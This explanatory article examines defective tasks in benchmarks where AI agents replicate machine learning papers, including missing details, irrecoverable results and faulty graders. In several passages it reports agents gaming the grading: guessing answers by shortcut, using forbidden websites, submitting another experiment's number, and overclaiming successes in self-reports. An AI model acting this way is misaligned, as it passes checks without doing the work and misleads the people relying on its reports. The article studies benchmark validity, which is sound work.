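# Defective tasks in benchmarks that ask AI agents to replicate machine learning papers

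## What a replication benchmark asks and where it can go wrong

A replication benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI agent must recover results from published research papers. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, a program that gives the model instructions and tools, such as a command line and a file reader, and runs it in a loop. For each paper, the benchmark's builders pick a target, usually a number from a table or figure, and check whether the agent gets it. Some benchmarks let the agent run the paper's original code, while others require it to rebuild the experiment from the text, which can take a human expert several days or more.

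People read the scores as evidence about whether AI can do research. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor et al., 2024) describes reproducing existing work as a necessary step towards agents that conduct new research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) offers its benchmark as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This reading assumes that an agent passes if, and only if, it does the work correctly. The assumption fails for defective tasks, where the mark depends on something other than the agent's work. For example, the paper may omit a setting, a dataset may have disappeared from the web, or the benchmark's builders may have stored the wrong answer.

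### One task from start to finish

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) uses a paper on a method named SharpZO as its running example. The paper claims that SharpZO improves prompt tuning, which adapts a model by adjusting its prompts rather than the model itself, and does so without the backward computation that ordinary training needs. The replication target is a test accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, using a particular version of the image-and-text model CLIP and 16 training examples per class. Papers usually headline their largest experiment, but the RECLAIM builders chose the one that was cheapest to run while still supporting the central claim, and they fixed that choice before any agent ran.

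The agent receives the text of the paper, any supplement, the target, and links to whatever artifacts the authors released, such as code, data, trained model weights, and configuration files. The builders withhold the exact configuration of the target experiment, so the agent has to work out which settings produced 79.42%.

Next the agent needs an environment: the operating system, packages, hardware, files and network access in which the experiment will run. It installs the software, resolves conflicts between packages, and draws GPU time from a fixed allowance. It then runs the paper's code, or writes its own if there is none, and obtains a number. Finally, it reports what it ran, what it measured and whether it believes the result holds.

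A grader compares the agent's number with the ground truth, the answer that the benchmark stores as correct. In RECLAIM the ground truth is the number in the paper, with a tolerance around it, and the grader is a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Because an agent could copy 79.42% out of the paper, the grader checks the logs as well as the report and gives a copied number a score of zero.

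### Three designs

In CORE-Bench, the oldest of the three benchmarks that matter most here, agents rerun code. Siegel and colleagues built it from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" of code, data and software that other people can run. They filtered 5,090 capsules down to 90, requiring among other things that the code finish in under 45 minutes, give results with little variation, and run on their own machines. They set aside 45 papers for developing agents and 45 for testing them. The papers come from computer science, medicine and social science, so only some are about machine learning.

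The builders wrote one to eight questions about the output of each capsule, such as the test accuracy of a neural network after its tenth pass through the data, or the colour of a line in a figure. An agent passes the task only if it answers every question correctly. At the easy level, it gets the output of a finished run and only has to find the answers. At the medium level, it gets a Dockerfile, a file of instructions that a computer can use to rebuild the original software environment. At the hard level, which has 45 test tasks, it gets the code, the data and a README file, but no Dockerfile or run script.

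The ground truth in CORE-Bench comes from three manual runs of each capsule, not from the papers. The builders accept a number that falls inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which they would expect the result of another run to land. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run. In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the hard tasks. The builders have since declared on their leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, that the benchmark is solved.

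PaperBench agents must rebuild 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from scratch, without looking at the authors' repositories. Each agent submits its code with a script that runs everything, and the builders run that script on a fresh machine to distinguish computed results from ones the agent typed into a file. They grade submissions on 8,316 rubric items, which they wrote with an author of each paper. Each item is a pass-or-fail requirement that the agent wrote a certain piece of code, that the code ran, or that a result matched. The items form a weighted tree. If a branch has two items with weights 3 and 1 and the submission meets only the heavier one, the branch scores 75%, and scores combine this way up to the root. Only 566 items, about 7%, concern a match with the paper's results, although their share of the score depends on their weights. A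 PaperBench score is therefore mostly partial credit, whereas a CORE-Bench task is graded all or nothing.

RECLAIM covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine learning conference, and sorts them into three tiers by what their authors released. The agent has code, data and weights for the 34 "Run" papers. The 33 "Retrain" papers lack weights, so the agent must train the model first. The other 33, the "Reimplement" papers, have no code. The best agent in each tier recovered 41% of the targets for Run, 27% for Retrain and 15% for Reimplement.

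### Four places where a task can be defective

A paper may be underspecified, meaning that several reasonable procedures fit its text but give different results. Suppose a paper describes a model as trained "until convergence" and gives no stopping rule. One reader stops after ten passes through the data and another after fifty, and they report different accuracies, though both followed the text. PaperBench is especially prone to this problem because its agents are not allowed to open the original code, which contains the missing value. Starace and colleagues selected papers for sufficient detail and still wrote an addendum for every one, with clarifications from the original authors. CORE-Bench largely avoids the problem because its capsules include the settings. However, providing artifacts along with the text creates another problem when the two disagree. For 7 of the RECLAIM papers, a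 released model card or configuration file gives a different setting from the paper, and an agent that trusts the file may measure the wrong thing.

Sometimes nobody can recover the reported result, even with a complete description. Siegel and colleagues rejected one capsule because the "spike probability" it computes came out at 0.42 on their first run and 0.78 on their second. If they had used the first number as ground truth, an agent could have run the same code correctly and still failed. They guarded against this by rerunning everything. The RECLAIM builders compare agents' results with the number in the paper and did not reproduce the experiments themselves. When an agent misses the target, they cannot tell whether it made a mistake or followed the paper faithfully and got a different result because of different hardware or a different random seed (the number that starts a program's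 random choices).

The environment may no longer support the experiment. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the hard level of CORE-Bench and found a task that required the agent to download a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. This is an example of bit rot, where code that once worked fails because the packages, links or services it depends on have changed or disappeared. Such a task may have had no mistakes when the benchmark was released, so checking it carefully at that time doesn't ensure that it will keep working.

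The question or the grader can be wrong even when every earlier part of the task is sound. In one example from Nadgir and colleagues, a question required the highest value on the vertical axis of a plot, but the stored answer was the lowest. Graders that use a language model also misjudge work. Starace and colleagues compared theirs with human experts on replication attempts for five papers, and it agreed with the experts on 83% of the rubric items. Its errors will include both crediting incorrect work and rejecting correct work.

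### Wrongly failed and wrongly passed tasks

On a wrongly failed task, correct work is either marked wrong or impossible. The plot with the wrong stored answer and the task with the dead link are both examples. On a wrongly passed task, an agent can be marked correct without doing the work the task is meant to test.

Nadgir and colleagues describe a question that asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could guess the label because matplotlib, the library that drew the plot, assigns colours to lines in a fixed default order. Another question asked how many methodological counter-arguments researchers had offered in defence of studies that had failed to replicate. An agent could answer by counting the rows marked TRUE in a spreadsheet, without doing the analysis.

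To prevent guessing, Siegel and colleagues gave every CORE-Bench task at least one question with an answer too open-ended to guess, and an agent fails the task if it gets any answer wrong. This rule does not stop an agent from finding the answer in a file already in the repository. At the hard level, Nadgir and colleagues counted 20 tasks with shortcuts of this kind and 15 with errors in the question, the stored answer, the grading or the materials; four tasks had both. They did not count it as a shortcut when an agent ran only the part of the code it needed, or wrote a short script in place of the full pipeline, as long as it still carried out the right computation.

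When a task has a shortcut, an agent may pass by taking it or by running the experiment, and the pass mark does not distinguish the two. The later benchmarks try to tell them apart by examining how the agent worked. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden websites, found 10 runs that had used them, and set the scores of those runs to zero.

If the score is read as a measure of research ability, wrongly failed tasks make agents look weaker than they are, and wrongly passed tasks make them look stronger. Even if these errors cancelled out in the average, they could change how the agents rank. An agent that looks for existing answers gains points on tasks with shortcuts, while one that runs every experiment gets no extra credit for doing so and still loses points on tasks with a wrong ground truth.

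### Defects and difficulties

A task should count as defective if a skilled person with the same materials, tools and time could not reach an answer that the grader accepts. Getting a messy repository to run is unpleasant, but it is a fair test of an agent if such a person could do it, and arguably the point of the benchmark. A task that requires a dataset that no longer exists is defective because nobody could complete it, so it can't measure an agent's ability.

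One CORE-Bench task shows that a task can be badly flawed and still be fair. The agent must run an image or data classifier written in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and report its AUC, a measure of how well it separates classes. The code crashes while loading data because the task sits so deep in the file system that a path exceeds a limit of 108 bytes, which has nothing to do with the science. Several of the agents that Nadgir and colleagues ran worked out the cause, changed one setting and got the right number. Another agent found its data folder empty because of broken links, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted the AUC of a different experiment. A different agent had the same broken links and replaced them with new ones. Because the first agent could also have fixed the links with what it had, its failed run counts against it.

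Hardware can cause similar problems. The cluster that Salunkhe and colleagues used has ARM processors, for which some packages have no ready-made version. Five failures by one model, MiniMax-M2.7, resulted from these missing packages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash encountered the same problem and, for one paper, built the missing package from source code. A single genuine success is enough to show that a task is possible, but if every agent fails, the task may be broken or just hard, and someone has to inspect it to find out which.

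It is hardest to tell whether a task is defective when the paper leaves out a detail. Researchers routinely fill small gaps, and knowing the customary choice is part of their skill. If a paper omits the batch size, for example, but any ordinary value gives the same accuracy, the omission does no harm. An omission is a defect when reasonable choices lead to results that differ by more than the grader tolerates and the agent can't determine from the paper or the artifacts which choice to make.

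## Papers that leave out details needed to repeat them

A machine learning experiment depends on many small decisions, and a paper rarely has room for all of them. It may omit hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far the model changes at each step). It may not describe preprocessing, which is what researchers do to the data before training, such as resizing images or throwing out damaged records. It may also leave out how they split the data into training and test examples, the rule for when to stop training, or the random seed. Evaluation details can be missing too, including the exact formula for the score and which saved version of the model they tested.

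The number of procedures consistent with a paper grows exponentially with the number of choices it leaves unstated. If a paper omits five choices and each has three reasonable values, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible procedures. Trying them all usually takes too much compute. If one run took two hours on a GPU, 243 runs would take 486 hours, about five times the largest allowance that Salunkhe and colleagues give for any paper in RECLAIM (96 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU). So the agent has to guess. A researcher who picks the value the paper used 90% of the time on each choice gets all five right in about 59% of attempts, compared with 0.4% for someone guessing at random.

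The figure of 243 overstates the problem if some of the choices hardly affect the result. One person carried out the best-known attempt to measure how often missing details in real papers prevent replication.

### Raff's 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff analysed his attempts to implement 255 papers between 2012 and 2017, mostly for a software library he was writing. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017. He wrote all the code himself and excluded any paper whose released code he had looked at before succeeding, to test whether the text alone was enough.

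He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For large speed-ups he required only the right order of magnitude, so a measured 300-fold gain confirmed a claim of 700-fold. If a paper compared methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to hold. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of those reported. By these standards he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%, and failed with 93.

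Raff then recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with success. The counts for six of those ten are below.

| Feature | Value | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to implement the paper | One | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| | Four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters | Given | 138 of 192 (72%) |
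| | Partly given | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| | Not given | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | None | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| | Terse list of steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| | Mostly complete | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| | Nearly real code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Emphasis | Empirical | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| | Balanced | 65 of 91 (71%) |
| | Theoretical | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Length of the program | Up to 500 lines | 82 of 103 (80%) |
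| | 500 to 1,500 lines | 50 of 88 (57%) |
| | Over 1,500 lines | 30 of 64 (47%) |
| Hardware needed | Desktop | 135 of 213 (63%) |
| | Consumer GPU | 24 of 29 (83%) |
| | Server | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| | Cluster | 0 of 10 (0%) |

Raff succeeded in reproducing a paper almost twice as often when it gave its hyperparameters, or at least the range its authors searched and how they chose within it. He still failed with 54 papers that gave them all. He also reproduced 21 that gave none, so a skilled reader can sometimes work out the missing values.

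The strongest relationship, with the number of readings, is a little circular because Raff reread papers he could not yet implement, so the count partly measures the difficulty it is supposed to explain. Oddly, papers whose pseudocode was a terse list of steps were reproduced less often than papers with no pseudocode. Raff's explanation is that readers of such lists have to look elsewhere in the paper for the details, while papers without pseudocode explain the method in some other way.

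The other significant features were the paper's topic, its tables, its equations and whether its authors answered email. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 deep learning papers and none of the six on Bayesian methods, though he warns that he was not an expert in every topic. He was more likely to reproduce papers with more tables per page, perhaps because a table gives an exact number to aim for, and less likely to reproduce papers with more equations. Papers he could implement after a single reading had 2.25 equations per page, against 3.6 to 3.9 for the rest.

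The year of publication, the venue, the presence of an appendix, and the release of code that Raff had not looked at made no significant difference to whether Raff could reproduce a paper. The finding about code matters for PaperBench because it means that the existence of a repository is not evidence that the paper's text contains enough detail to replicate the work without it.

Raff also emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies seem to have supplied details the papers lacked, which Raff says he was often asking for. Authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him try harder. The 50 papers also seem to have been harder than average to reproduce, since he reproduced 46% of them against 68% of the others.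 Even so, such a large gap between the papers with and without replies is hard to explain without missing information.

Unfortunately, Raff did not record why each attempt failed. Looking back, he recalled ambiguous notation, steps missing from the algorithm, equations whose derivatives the authors had not written out, and unstated "minor" details that changed the results a great deal. He rarely suspected that a result was false. (Some results do fail even with the authors' code, which is a separate problem.)

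Raff may have failed to replicate some of the 93 papers only because he stopped too soon, so they can't all be counted as defective. He made all the attempts himself, and his longest successful one took four and a half years of on-and-off work. His 63.5% success rate also can't be taken as the highest score an agent could get on a replication benchmark, because his standard was looser than RECLAIM's and he had no fixed time limit.

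### Documentation since 2014

Raff's sample ends in 2017, and documentation has improved since. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. For the 52,328 that were not theoretical, they recorded whether each paper provided pseudocode, open code and open data, and whether it described the data splits, hardware, software versions and experimental setup. The share of papers with at least five of these seven items rose from 8% to 43%, but the share with all seven rose from 0.1% to only 1.7%.

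Coakley and colleagues' main estimate is that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They inferred these rates and did not try to reproduce any of the papers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen and colleagues, 2024), a replication study of 30 AI studies, had found success rates of 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data only. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and roughly 27% had only the data, so the estimate is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. It counts papers with private data as not reproducible.

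Those two rates come from very few papers. The 86% is six successes out of seven, and the 33% is five out of fifteen. For six out of seven, the Wilson method, which Coakley and colleagues use for their error bars, gives a range of about 49% to 97% for the true rate. They also assume that both rates held at every conference throughout the decade. The estimate therefore tracks how much researchers share, and would keep rising with sharing even if the shared code got worse.

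More code sharing does little to help an agent that must work from the text, as in PaperBench or the Reimplement tier of RECLAIM. From 2019 to 2024, the share of papers with open code grew by 5.8 percentage points a year and the share naming their hardware by 7.6, while the share describing the experimental setup grew by only 1.3 and the share giving the data splits by 0.4. Slow growth can also mean that most papers already included the item. But a yes-or-no check doesn't show whether a description is complete. A paper that gives its learning rate but not its stopping rule might well pass as describing its setup.

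The RECLAIM builders ran into these gaps when they set GPU allowances, because they needed to know how much computation each target experiment takes. They could read this directly from only 20 of their 100 papers, all from 2025, and had to estimate the rest.

### Papers that disagree with their own code

Released code fills the gaps in a paper only if it does what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, covering 72 papers. Of these, 42 come from GitHub issues, where users report problems with code, and 50 from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. In 55% of the discrepancies, called "differences", the code does something other than what the paper describes. The rest are "paper omissions", where the code has an important component that the paper never mentions, and "code omissions", where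 the code lacks a step that the paper includes.

One example concerns FiLM, a technique for adjusting a layer of a neural network according to some extra input. The paper describes computing two quantities, σ and μ, from the extra input, then multiplying the layer's values by σ and adding μ. But the code first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If σ is 3, the paper's method triples the layer's values, while the code multiplies them by about 0.95. The sigmoid means the multiplication can shrink values but can't enlarge them or reverse their sign.

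An agent that follows this paper will build a different network from the one in the repository. If the published number came from the repository's version, the agent may miss the target because it followed the paper. Agents on CORE-Bench would not have this problem, since that benchmark's ground truth comes from the released code.

An agent may miss the conflict even if it has both the paper and the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave both to 22 language models and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. Paper omissions were the hardest type to find. A reader can look for each step of a paper in the code, but the code also contains many details that no paper needs to mention, and nothing in the text marks the few that matter.

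SciCoQA defines a discrepancy fairly strictly, excluding ordinary bugs and any default setting that differs from the paper but that the user can change through a configuration file or a command. Such defaults can still mislead an agent. A similar problem affects the 7 RECLAIM papers whose released model card or configuration file contradicts the text. RECLAIM's grader checks each run against the configuration of the target experiment, so an agent that trusts the released file can run it without errors and still fail.

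In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that users complained most often about setups that did not match the paper. They collected 7,553 GitHub issues about reproducibility from the repositories of 1,149 papers published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS (2022 and 2024) and ICLR (2026). They classified the issues by whether the code crashed or ran without an error, and by whether the problem was in the setup or arose later. Between 52% and 59% of the issues at each venue were classified as "silent wrong setup", meaning that the scripts may run but the released settings, data, model weights or evaluation do not match those intended for the paper. An agent may therefore get no error message to alert it to the mismatch.

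These figures do not show how common such problems are across the literature, because Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one relevant reported issue. A repository may have no reported issues because nobody has used it. To check this, they had an agent inspect three repositories with no reported issues. It flagged 18 problems, and they confirmed 14 by reviewing the evidence by hand.

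Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could predict the users' complaints by reading the paper and the code without running anything. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.5, identified 25.4% of the ICLR issues exactly and came close on about another third. When the agent did not have the paper, its exact matches fell to 20.9%, since a user cannot tell that a setting is wrong without knowing what the authors intended.

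### Twelve analyses of one group of stars

Researchers rarely measure how much a replication's result can vary when the original paper leaves out details. In the clearest example, from astronomy, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had AI agents reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues on old, metal-poor stars around the centre of the Milky Way. The agents had to estimate the spatial extent of this population, which the 2022 paper puts at about 2.7 kiloparsecs (about 8,800 light years).

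Every run recovered the qualitative finding that these stars concentrate towards the centre, but the runs did not match the paper's numbers. Applying the paper's selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000. Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the paper left open: which of three candidate definitions of the sample to use, whether to exclude the part of the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct the measured parallaxes for a known error.

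Parallax is the small apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth goes round the Sun, and astronomers use it to work out distance. The distance in kiloparsecs is one divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond. The Gaia space telescope, which made the measurements, reports parallaxes that are slightly too small, and astronomers correct them by adding about 0.02 in the same units. This correction matters for distant stars. A measured parallax of 0.125 puts a star 8 kiloparsecs away, roughly the distance of the galactic centre, and adding 0.02 reduces that to 6.9 kiloparsecs.

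Wang and colleagues combined three sample definitions, two treatments of the sky and two treatments of parallax into twelve analyses. They fixed all twelve before running any, and did not use the published value to choose among them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, or from 20% below the published value to 31% above it. One analysis, which used the whole sky and the parallax correction, gave about 2.70 kiloparsecs, close to the published value.

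That match is weaker evidence than it looks that the original procedure was followed. Twelve results spread over 1.37 kiloparsecs lie about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart on average, so one of them would probably fall close to any published value in the range. Similarly, a machine learning agent that keeps changing unstated settings until it gets the target number may pass the grader with a procedure that differs from the original.

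Rix and colleagues give the correction of 0.02 and cite the work it comes from, but not in the passage on the calculation it affects. The agents read the value but did not connect it to that calculation until all twelve results were in. An astronomer might have applied it routinely. Taking the correction as given removes half of the twelve analyses, so some of what looked like an omission came from the agents' poor reading. The paper still leaves out a necessary detail, because even careful reading would not explain why the stated rule selects 10,000 stars too many.

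Wang and colleagues also audited 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 had at least one ambiguity that left no single way to reach the reported number. One paper gives the number of simulations as 330 in the text, and as 1,000 and 200 in two parts of a figure. Wang and colleagues caution that some items on their list may come from errors in extracting the text, and that another team might classify the items differently. Their own preprint leaves blank the names of the models, their settings and the number of runs, so it is hard to say whether a stronger agent would have seen the relevance of the correction straight away.

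A benchmark builder cannot tell from an agent's failure alone whether the paper left out a necessary detail. Someone has to check the paper, and often only its authors can settle the question.

### Asking the authors

Starace and colleagues wrote each PaperBench rubric with the paper's author. Each one took several weeks, from a close reading and a first draft through revisions to final sign-off. The author knows the experiment well enough to say which requirements are essential to it and which only reflect one way of writing the code. The rubrics weight requirements by importance rather than difficulty.

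The next step was the addendum, which the agent receives with the paper. It contains the authors' clarifications and lists the parts of the paper that the agent need not replicate. For the model trained "until convergence", the author could supply the actual stopping rule for the addendum. For some papers, Starace and colleagues wrote a second addendum that only the grader sees, with reference information to help it recognise correct work. The agent never sees the rubric, so it still has to work out from the paper what a full replication involves.

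Supplying missing details makes grading considerably fairer. An agent that ignores a stopping rule it was given is at fault. But when nobody supplies the rule, an agent that makes a different reasonable choice loses the rubric items for matching the results, although it may keep the credit for its code. Raff's experience with email suggests that supplying such details can make a large difference, though there are other possible explanations for his figures.

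The argument against addenda is that the agent no longer works from the paper as published. Someone who picks a paper from a conference website gets no addendum, and a large part of their work is noticing missing details and finding sensible values for them. A benchmark that fills these gaps in advance does not test this skill. Salunkhe and colleagues make a related complaint about benchmarks that decide beforehand what the agent will get, either by withholding code or by keeping only papers whose code runs. They argue that such benchmarks cannot show what happens with papers outside the selection.

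Researchers can also go beyond the published text by writing to the authors. About half of those Raff contacted replied. PaperBench treats the agent like a researcher who always gets a reply, which is generous but not absurd. It is less generous than email in one respect, because the agent cannot ask follow-up questions. The agent gets only the clarifications that the builders and authors thought to include, and people who know a method well easily leave out steps they take for granted.

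The addenda help if the score is meant to measure whether an agent can build and run a complex experiment, since without them a low score could reflect gaps in the papers. But they make the score a poor guide to how the agent would do on papers without such help, where it would probably do worse. Researchers could separate the ability to build and run experiments from the ability to fill gaps by testing the same agents with and without the addenda and comparing the scores. A small drop without the addenda would mean that the agent was good at filling gaps or that the gaps were harmless.

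Consultation is also slow. Several weeks of work per paper is manageable for 20 papers, but RECLAIM has 100, and its builders intend to replace them every year with papers from new conferences. They limit human work to checking the selected papers, which makes yearly renewal practical but leaves agents to handle any details the papers omit.

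## Published results that cannot be recovered

An agent can have the code, the data and a complete description of an experiment and still get a different number from the one in the paper. The published number may have come from a lucky run, or from a mistake that a careful replication would not repeat. The authors may also have released a different model from the one they tested. If a benchmark uses the published number as its ground truth, an agent in any of these situations can do everything right and fail.

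### Chance in the original run

The random seed usually fixes a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and sometimes which examples end up in the test set. Training the same model again with a different seed will usually change its accuracy a little.

The effect of seed variation depends on the grader's tolerance. Suppose that accuracy follows a normal distribution across seeds, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that the grader accepts any result within one point of the published number. If the published number is the average of many runs, a faithful rerun passes about 68% of the time. If it comes from a single run, it also varies with the seed. The gap between the two runs then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, and the rerun passes only 52% of the time.

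A rerun is less likely to match a published result if that result was the best of several runs. The best of ten runs is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is one point, a single rerun has to land between 0.54 and 2.54 points above the mean to come within one point of that result, which happens about 29% of the time. A more careful agent that averaged ten runs would get a good estimate of the true mean but pass only about 4% of the time. An agent that kept the best of its ten runs would pass about 92% of the time.

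Authors can publish a lucky run without meaning to. If they try ten settings that make no real difference and report the best one, they have picked the luckiest of ten runs, and a reader who sees only that setting cannot tell that the result was luck.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation, because hardware and software affect the arithmetic. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Different GPUs and software versions may add the same numbers in different orders. The differences are tiny at first, but each training step builds on the last, and after thousands of steps two models trained from the same seed can make different predictions on some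 test examples.

Widening a benchmark's tolerance to allow for all this can let failed replications pass. If a paper claims a two-point improvement over an older method, a tolerance of three points would also pass an agent that ran the older method by mistake. The CORE-Bench builders avoided this problem by storing the results of their own runs, which takes much less computing time for short programs than for an experiment that runs for days on a GPU.

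### Mistakes in the original work

Data leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches the model during training. For example, 200 of the 1,000 images in a test set might also appear in the training set. If the model gets those 200 right because it has seen them, and gets 70% of the other 800 right, its reported accuracy will be 76%. An agent that rebuilds the experiment and removes the duplicates will get about 70% and miss the target, while one that reruns the released code with the duplicates still in place will get 76% and pass. A task built on this result would therefore penalize good practice if the agent had to rebuild the experiment, but not if it only had to rerun the code.

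Ordinary coding errors have the same effect. Rerunning the original code reproduces both the error and the published number, but an agent that writes its own code from the paper will probably not make the same error.

Such problems seem to be common in recent papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly sampled 100 empirical papers from the conference's main track. Their system, AuditOwl, uses a language model to compare each paper's claims with its code, then runs a second pass that tries to refute the first pass's findings. AuditOwl could retrieve code for 87 of the papers. It raised 609 discrepancies in them and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper and the code, but some were technical bugs or serious errors of method.

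Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings. They judged two to be wrong and another ten to be trivial, so AuditOwl raises few false alarms. They checked only what AuditOwl had flagged, which gives little evidence about what it missed. Many of the discrepancies may also not change the headline number.

In just 8% of the papers, AuditOwl could find the code behind every result it traced. This is a problem for benchmark builders because a paper's public repository can lack the code for the result they chose as a target.

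Released weights can also differ from the ones in the paper. SAI Labs, an American company that reviews research, found a paper whose main selling point was training only 0.77% of a base model's parameters. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press account of the company's work, the checkpoint (the saved copy of the trained model) had 6.31% of its parameters trained. An agent that evaluates this checkpoint may well get the published accuracy, but for a model that the paper does not describe. An agent that follows the paper and trains 0.77% may fall short of that accuracy. In another paper, SAI Labs found a table of scores that the authors attributed to a judge model, but the repository contained neither the judge model nor any script that could compute the table.

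Checking that a paper's artifacts exist does not catch results that cannot be recovered from them. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues counted an artifact as available if a program could access it, and people then checked the evidence for each paper. This is a sensible way to sort papers into tiers, but it does not establish that the released weights produce the published number, which requires running them.

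### Attempts by people

When a person who knows the field fails to recover a number, there is at least some reason to doubt it. But such attempts are slow, and the samples are small. In the replication study by Gundersen and colleagues, one of the seven papers with open code and data failed to replicate. This shows that open code and data are not always enough, but seven papers are too few to show how often replication fails despite them. Raff attempted many more papers but used no original code, so his failures include both papers that left out necessary details and results that were never recoverable.

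In 2026, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce 20 papers from machine learning and social science within three hours, either alone or with an AI agent. Those with an agent took less than half as long on average. All of their sessions finished within the limit, while a fifth of the sessions without an agent ran out of time.

Since the experiment was randomised and every assisted session finished, the unfinished sessions are more likely to mean that three hours was too short for some people working alone than that the papers were at fault. A person's failure to reproduce a result is stronger evidence against the paper if they had ample time, and stronger still if the run finished and gave a different number.

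### A public challenge with 2,226 papers

Coding agents have made it possible to attempt thousands of replications. In a challenge from 15 July to 2 August 2026, volunteers used them to test papers from that year's ICML. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), each participant picked a paper, had an agent test its claims one at a time, and published a "logbook" of the experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge then gave a verdict on the claims.

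Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge marked at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. These groups overlap because a paper can have one claim that holds and another that fails.

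The 49% of papers without a verified claim are not necessarily bad. Many of the remaining tests were inconclusive, often because artifacts were missing or because participants had tested a claim at a much smaller scale than in the original paper. Compute was limited, and all 750 of Hugging Face's GPU credit grants were gone by the third day.

In its instructions for *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face asked agents to run at least one substantial experiment on each empirical claim where feasible. Otherwise, agents could run a reduced version, but had to label it "toy" and explain what had prevented a full experiment. They had to attempt a reproduction even when no code had been released. They could also replace the paper's language model with a similar open one without labeling the test a toy, provided the model was not itself the paper's contribution. A verified claim may therefore hold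 for a different model from the one in the paper, and a falsified claim may have failed because of the substitution.

Some of the toy tests were very small. In one participant's logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the test consisted of ten maths problems, of which the model solved three. It solved no others when allowed more than one attempt at each. From so few problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%, a range wide enough to hide most of the improvements that papers report. The participant labelled the results as toy-scale, as the rules required. Another participant tested a method for matching photographs of the same place taken from different viewpoints, and concluded in a collection on Hugging Face that the method's headline result of 18% "does not reproduce at reduced scale". This leaves open whether the result would reproduce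 at full scale.

Small tests are better suited to claims that something always holds, because one counterexample refutes such a claim. The errors that Abid lists as confirmed include a flawed theorem about robustness, code that used a different loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length. But a short test can also wrongly support a claim. Some counterexamples appeared only late in a run, and agents that stopped early missed them.

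#### How the verdicts were checked

Agents are poor judges of their own replications. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, while the grader confirmed only ten of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 successes when the grader confirmed 27. The organisers of the ICML challenge told their language-model judge not to trust agents' assessments of their own work. Salunkhe and colleagues add that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Some of these claims were wrong, but some authors the organisers contacted confirmed errors and began to correct them.

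The verified claims got less attention. The organisers reviewed the prize winners' logbooks, but the other "verified" verdicts seem to rest mainly on the automated judge. It assessed the evidence in each logbook separately, which helps explain how the same claim could receive opposite verdicts.

Replying to a post by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, a commenter gave an unofficial recount of the verdicts. The commenter found 405 claims in 240 papers that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. ProCreations had 267 claims marked as falsified, and for 142 of them another participant had a verified verdict on exactly the same text.

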